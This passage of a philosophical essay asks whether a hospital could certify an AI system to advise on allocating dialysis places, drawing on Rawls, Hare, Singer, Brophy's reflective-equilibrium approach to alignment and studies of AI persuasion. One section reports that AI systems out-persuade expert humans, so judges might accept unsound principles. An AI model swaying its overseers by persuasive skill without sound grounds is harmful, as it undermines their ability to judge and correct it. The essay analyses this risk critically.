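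None of these studies measured errors in moral disputes, but models could easily share moral mistakes too. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking for shared errors with a small set of trusted examples. In ethics, these would be cases on which competent people agree, so they might not reveal mistakes about harder cases. The hospital should therefore treat agreement among three leading models as little more than one opinion.

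### When the AI argues for its own principles

If the system takes part in the free discussion that Rawls's test of acceptance requires, the judges may accept a principle because the system is skilled at persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. They were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

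AI models' persuasive advantage over people seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. A model can also become more persuasive without its other abilities improving. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), developers can train very small models to persuade as well as the largest ones. People's acceptance of a model's arguments is therefore poor evidence that the model is a competent judge.

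Suppose judges who discuss principles among themselves accept 80 per cent of sound ones and 20 per cent of unsound ones. If a principle is as likely to be sound as not, their acceptance raises the probability that it is sound to 80 per cent. Now suppose an AI argues for every principle, and they accept 95 per cent of the sound ones and 75 per cent of the unsound ones. The probability after acceptance is only

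0.95 / (0.95 + 0.75) ≈ 56 per cent.

These figures are invented, and the experiments didn't test panels discussing moral principles. An AI might also persuade people by giving them good reasons they hadn't considered. To let the judges consider such reasons without relying on the AI's persuasive skill, the hospital could have people write short cases of equal length for and against the principle, including any useful points from the system. The judges could then discuss these cases without the system and vote again a month later.

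### Who certifies the certifiers?

If the people who write the tests, set the pass marks and choose the human judges also need certificates, the hospital faces an endless regress. Rawls stops the regress at people we already recognise in everyday life as reasonable or impartial. This works fairly well in a hospital where people know one another, but less well when a distant company presents a list of approved experts.

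Hubbard and colleagues note that AI companies often create the benchmarks for their own industry. A certifier who depends on those companies for income stands to gain when their systems pass, and Rawls would exclude a judgment from which the judge stands to gain. The hospital could instead let patients' groups and critics of the system choose some of the assessors, and publish the disputes it used so that outsiders could challenge the results.

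Using another AI as the certifier wouldn't end the regress. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it underrated models more accurate than itself. An AI certifier might therefore approve a system that shares its moral mistakes and mark down one that corrects them.

### Hare's and Singer's objections to the certificate

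Hare would say that the hospital has learnt only what certain people think about dialysis, and that the system learnt its answers from what other people wrote. This objection is stronger against the certificate than against Rawls. Rawls assumes that people can know right and wrong, and the hospital would also have to assume that training gave the system the same capacity or a reliable way of imitating it. The hospital can avoid this extra assumption by relying on the system only to predict what competent judges would accept. The certificate can provide evidence that the system predicts this reliably, but the moral authority then remains with the judges.

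Singer would point out that a model can inherit prejudices from its training text, and that human judges with the same prejudices won't notice them. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models gave more weight to liberal moral concerns, and less to conservative ones, than a representative sample of Americans did. More capable models differed more from the sample. This difference doesn't show that the models are prejudiced, because the average American may be wrong. But prejudice is easier to look for in a model than in a person, because staff can change a patient's sex, religion or job in thousands of records and see whether its verdicts change.

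### Reflective equilibrium as a method of alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, or according to acceptable values. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) proposes using wide reflective equilibrium for this. Developers would revise both a model's written principles and people's judgments about its behaviour.

Brophy thinks current methods partly resemble this process. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles, and developers train it on the results. Brophy says this method doesn't revise the principles when they lead to bad answers, and he wants both the answers and the principles to be open to revision.

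Suppose the hospital's system follows the principle that the patient with more to lose gets the place, and reviewers notice that it favours high earners because they lose more money by missing work. Training it to follow the principle more closely would make this worse. Under Brophy's proposal, developers could change the principle to compare the share of income each patient would lose. Research on how wording affects judgment might also lead developers to reconsider the reviewers' opinions.

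This is sensible, and a company could do it by rewriting its document between versions of a model. But somebody still has to decide whose judgments count. If only the developers' judgments count, the developers may fit the principles to their own prejudices. Rawls's 1951 procedure could help the company select competent people from outside.

Two companies might also reach different equilibria and certify systems that recommend different patients. Brophy suggests comparing the results by their scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence, as scientists compare theories. He thinks some reasonable disagreement may be healthy, but such disagreement is harder to accept for a patient whose place depends on which system the hospital bought.

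### Should an AI adviser offer reasons or authority?

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, think an AI moral adviser should help people see reasons for themselves. They distinguish deference from what they call inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja it is raining, she has to trust him, but if he points to the window, she can see the rain herself. Similarly, an AI can draw someone's attention to a good moral reason even if it has no beliefs or expertise.

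They also worry that people who just follow advice will lose their moral skills through lack of practice, as drivers who depend on satellite navigation get worse at finding their way. They therefore prefer a Socratic adviser, which asks questions and leaves the user to work out an answer. In the hospital, it might ask the committee what an unemployed patient does during the day. The committee could then discover its mistake without needing a certificate for the system.

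This is a good reason to prefer advisers that give reasons, but users still have to trust them. An adviser can mislead someone by choosing which facts to point out, and a persuasive AI can produce true but one-sided information faster than a person can check it. Landes and colleagues also accept that users can learn only as much this way as their patience, knowledge and abilities allow.

Their main concern is whether the adviser makes its users better people, which they explicitly distinguish from whether users end up doing the right thing. Tomas and Irene presumably care more about a fair decision than about the committee's moral development. A busy committee might reasonably follow the advice if it had evidence that the advice was reliable.

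### How much reliance could the certificate support?

Hubbard and colleagues think tests of separate abilities could help institutions decide where to use an AI system, though they want high standards before anyone entrusts it with ethical decisions. A defender of limited reliance can add that we already use imperfect human judges and let people appeal. If a later version of the hospital's system agreed with the judges in all of 110 new disputes, the hospital could be about 95 per cent confident that the system disagrees with them less than roughly 3 per cent of the time. This assumes that the 110 disputes are a representative sample and that future ones will resemble them.

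A sceptic can reject that assumption, because people most want a judge's help when a case is new. We can infer good verdicts on new cases from the marks of competence only if we know that the two go together in AI systems. Testing this brings back the credentials problem. Kierans and colleagues similarly count the lack of agreed data on what moral norms require as a central gap in current evaluations. A defender might answer that the same problem arises with human judges, but we have much longer experience of how abilities fit together in people than in AI systems.

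The sceptic seems right that passing tests of traits isn't enough. In the dialysis unit, those tests can rule out an obviously bad system, but the reasons to rely on one that passes are the tested principle and the record of agreement with people. The hospital could reasonably let the system draft decisions about evening places, with a person checking them and hearing appeals. The same certificate would not give the hospital a good reason to let the system decide who should receive a kidney transplant.
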